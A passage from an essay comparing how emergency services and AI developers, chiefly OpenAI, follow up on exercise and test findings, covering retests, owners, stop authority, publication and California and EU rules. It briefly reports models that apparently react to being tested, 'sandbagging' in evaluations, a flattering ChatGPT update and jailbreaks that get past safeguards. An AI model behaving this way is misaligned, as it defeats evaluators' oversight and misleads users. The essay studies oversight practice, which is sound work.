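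Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which benefits from looking careful and technically ahead. But the precautions also take computing power. The company estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much as the work it monitors.

### What is different about testing AI

An AI developer has much less excuse than a government for skipping a retest, because tests of AI models are easier to repeat. Exercise Cygnus took two years to arrange. OpenAI could compare Astra with its predecessor on over 54,000 simulated coding tasks, and found that Astra's behaviour raised a serious flag about half as often.

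Corrections can also spread much faster in AI models. After Columbine, new police tactics took eighteen months to reach every tactical team in the United States, which emergency managers thought impressively quick. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions in one night. But faults spread just as fast. The flattering update reached ChatGPT's users in about a day, whereas a badly trained fire crew endangers one ship. Models that anyone can download, like Llama, lose much of the advantage of fast correction.

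The tested system may react to the test, as some of Anthropic's models apparently did. OpenAI's framework lists "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in an evaluation than it would in real conditions, as a subject for research. If testers can't find a way round it, they are supposed to assume that the model is more capable than its score indicates. That rule is sensible for abilities but harder to apply to good behaviour, because nobody knows how far to mark down a good result.

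Finally, developers replace their models within months. Each new model gives them an obvious date for a retest, which Britain's pandemic planners never had. But training a new model can bring back an old fault, so OpenAI tries known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) on new models. Quick replacement also makes it tempting to dismiss findings about older models, although some findings, such as the Arlington testers' criticism of NIST's risk categories, don't depend on any particular model.

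### The disasters that did not happen

Most of the cases before the AI ones are famous because something went badly wrong, which makes organisations look worse than they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that exercises reveal 100 weaknesses and organisations correct 70 of them. Emergencies later test seven of the corrected weaknesses and three of the uncorrected ones. If the corrections work, the seven cause no disaster and nobody holds an inquiry. The other three cause disasters, and investigators find each time that an exercise had revealed the weakness. Anyone who read only the inquiry reports would conclude that organisations always ignore their exercises, although in this example they ignored 30 per cent of the findings.

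Hindsight makes missed lessons look more obvious than they were. An investigator knows which weakness mattered and can search the files for it, but the people who wrote those files had to choose among many. Greater Manchester Police had reportedly held more than 100 relevant exercises in two years, and most of them presumably revealed some weakness. Hindsight is less of a problem in the Manchester case than in most, because an inspector had singled out the officer's workload as urgent six months before the bombing.

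Audits are less affected because they do not depend on a disaster having followed. The Homeland Security inspectors reviewed corrective actions from FEMA's national exercises and found that fewer than 40 per cent were complete. In unannounced inspections, the US Navy found that ships which had not had a fire shared some of Bonhomme Richard's faults. These sources support the view that findings are often not followed through, though auditors tend to visit programmes already suspected of having problems.

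The bias affects claims about causes less than claims about frequency. Comparing a lesson that lapsed with one from the same exercise that did not can help show why it lapsed. After Cygnus, for example, officials drafted an emergency law but made little progress on social care, which needed money and staff that the board did not control.

In AI the bias can instead be toward success, because most reports of successful corrections come from the companies that made the corrections. Reports of near misses would help with both problems. The incident managers in Donahue and Tuohy's study wanted to read about near misses, but most agencies wrote formal reports only on major events.

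### When leaving a weakness alone makes sense

No organisation can correct everything. In principle, a correction is worth making if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a radio repeater for a hospital basement costs £30,000 and lasts ten years, and radio failure during a serious fire would do £5 million of harm. If the chance of such a fire is one in 1,000 each year, the expected harm over ten years is about £50,000, and the hospital should buy the repeater. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected harm is about £5,000, and the money would do more good elsewhere.

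People estimate the chances of rare disasters badly, and organisations have an interest in low estimates. Japan's nuclear regulator told power companies to ignore the possibility of a long blackout because it considered one improbable.

Even so, trying to correct everything would be a mistake. One fire chief asked Donahue and Tuohy where his department would find the capacity to act on after-action reports even if it read them all. Others complained that federal demands to prepare for terrorism crowded out training for the emergencies they were most likely to face. The UK Resilience Academy's non-binding *Lessons Management Best Practice Guidance* (2024) makes ranking the lessons a separate stage between identifying them and acting on them.

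A weakness has been accepted, rather than forgotten, only if somebody with authority chooses to accept it, writes down the reason, warns the people who depend on the weak point and sets a date to reconsider. OpenAI's framework provides for part of this by requiring the company's leaders to accept any remaining risk when they approve a release.

Ministers could reasonably have accepted the shortage of care places after Cygnus if they had seen the price of fixing it and dropped the plan that relied on those places. Cost is a poor excuse in many of the other cases, because a hotline, a briefing paper about South Korea and a few more fire drills would all have been cheap.

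### Which remedies work

The evidence on remedies comes from audits and individual cases, not controlled trials.

Of the remedies, retesting has the best support. The US Army showed that friendly fire incidents fell by more than half in exercises at its training centre, though other causes may have contributed. Anthropic got clearer evidence by adding a few rules to its sandbox test and running it again on the same models.

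A retest has to check the right thing. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI stopped repeating the ability tests on a model once its safeguards are in place, calling that approach flawed. Presumably this is because a model trained to refuse will do badly on such a test, even though it is still dangerous in the hands of someone who gets past the refusals. OpenAI now assesses the safeguards themselves, for example by having red teams try to break them.

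The next remedy is to name an owner for each problem, provided the owner has money and authority. South Korea's laboratory chiefs found a gap and filled it without asking anyone else. FEMA's contact people, who had little power, often left without being replaced, and the work stalled. The usual way of assigning owners can also miss problems. TEMA, Tennessee's emergency management agency, asks each organisation's reviewer to identify the problems within that organisation's authority and take responsibility for them, so a problem that falls between two organisations can end up on neither list. This is roughly what happened to the buses in New Orleans.

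Giving people the authority to stop work looks promising, but few organisations have tried it for long. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers had to persuade others that a model that seemed odd was a problem. Under the monitoring rules of August 2026, the people on call have to pause the work unless they can show that an alarm is false. Shifting the burden of proof in this way is probably more useful than adding another test. The Navy made a similar change when it extended its minimum safety standards to ships in maintenance. It has had no major fire on such a ship since, although it changed many other things at the same time.

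Unannounced drills are good at finding faults, as the Navy's surprise inspections were. But their value depends on what the organisation does with the findings, and it can ignore the report of a surprise inspection like any other.

Independent trackers have a similar limit. Homeland Security inspectors described FEMA's problems accurately in 2010 and found many of the same ones in 2012. OpenAI's first framework said that qualified outsiders would audit its evaluations. The second provides for outside testing only when the company thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a more extensive arrangement, in which four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) are assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, under rules on conflicts of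 interest, disputes and publication. It is too soon to know whether their criticisms will lead to changes.

Publication is the most disputed remedy. Lady Hallett wants governments to publish a report on every civil emergency exercise, so that outsiders can press them to act. Donahue and Tuohy instead argued for a law that would shield reports from freedom of information requests and limit their use in lawsuits, because people who fear punishment leave out details that others need. Their model was aviation, where American pilots and air traffic controllers can report incidents in confidence and the regulator has promised not to use the reports against them.

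The two proposals can be reconciled if an organisation keeps secret who made a mistake but publishes the weakness, the planned correction and its progress. Publication alone doesn't guarantee that the weakness will be corrected, because people can read a report and still fail to act on it, as officials did after Cygnus.

Deadlines have the weakest record. The British readiness board missed its first one, and the government has set a slower timetable for its report on Exercise Pegasus than Hallett recommended. AI developers take their release dates very seriously, but these usually make it harder to act on a test's findings. A release date helps only if an unresolved problem can delay the release.

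### What AI laws and codes require

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond the law.

California's act makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities, apply safeguards based on test results and review both before a release. The act does not set the thresholds itself, so a developer with a weak framework can comply by doing little, although its customers and critics can at least read what it has promised.

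The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce the serious risks they find, and report serious incidents together with possible corrective measures. A code of practice sets out in detail how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

| Remedy | California's act | EU code |
|---|---|---|
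| Named owners with budgets | The developer must describe its internal governance | Signatories assign responsibility for risks and provide staff, money and computing power |
| Deadlines | For reporting critical incidents, usually 15 days | For reporting serious incidents and updating risk assessments |
| Publication | Summaries of risk assessments for new models | Reports to the EU's AI Office, with public summaries where these would help reduce risk |
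| Unannounced drills | No | No |
| Independent tracking | The developer must describe how it uses outside assessors | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions, but no outside body to track every correction |
| Retests | No specific duty to retest a correction | Regular reassessment of the model's risks and safeguards |
| Authority to stop | Only as the developer's own framework provides | Signatories go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable |

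The code comes closest to a duty to act on what a test reveals. A signatory that judges a model's risks unacceptable must take measures such as restricting the model, withdrawing it or not releasing it. But the signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, within the code's limits, and is the first to judge whether a model meets them.

Legal rules can still widen what a company examines. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because the risk did not meet the new definition of severe harm. The EU code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers that risk.
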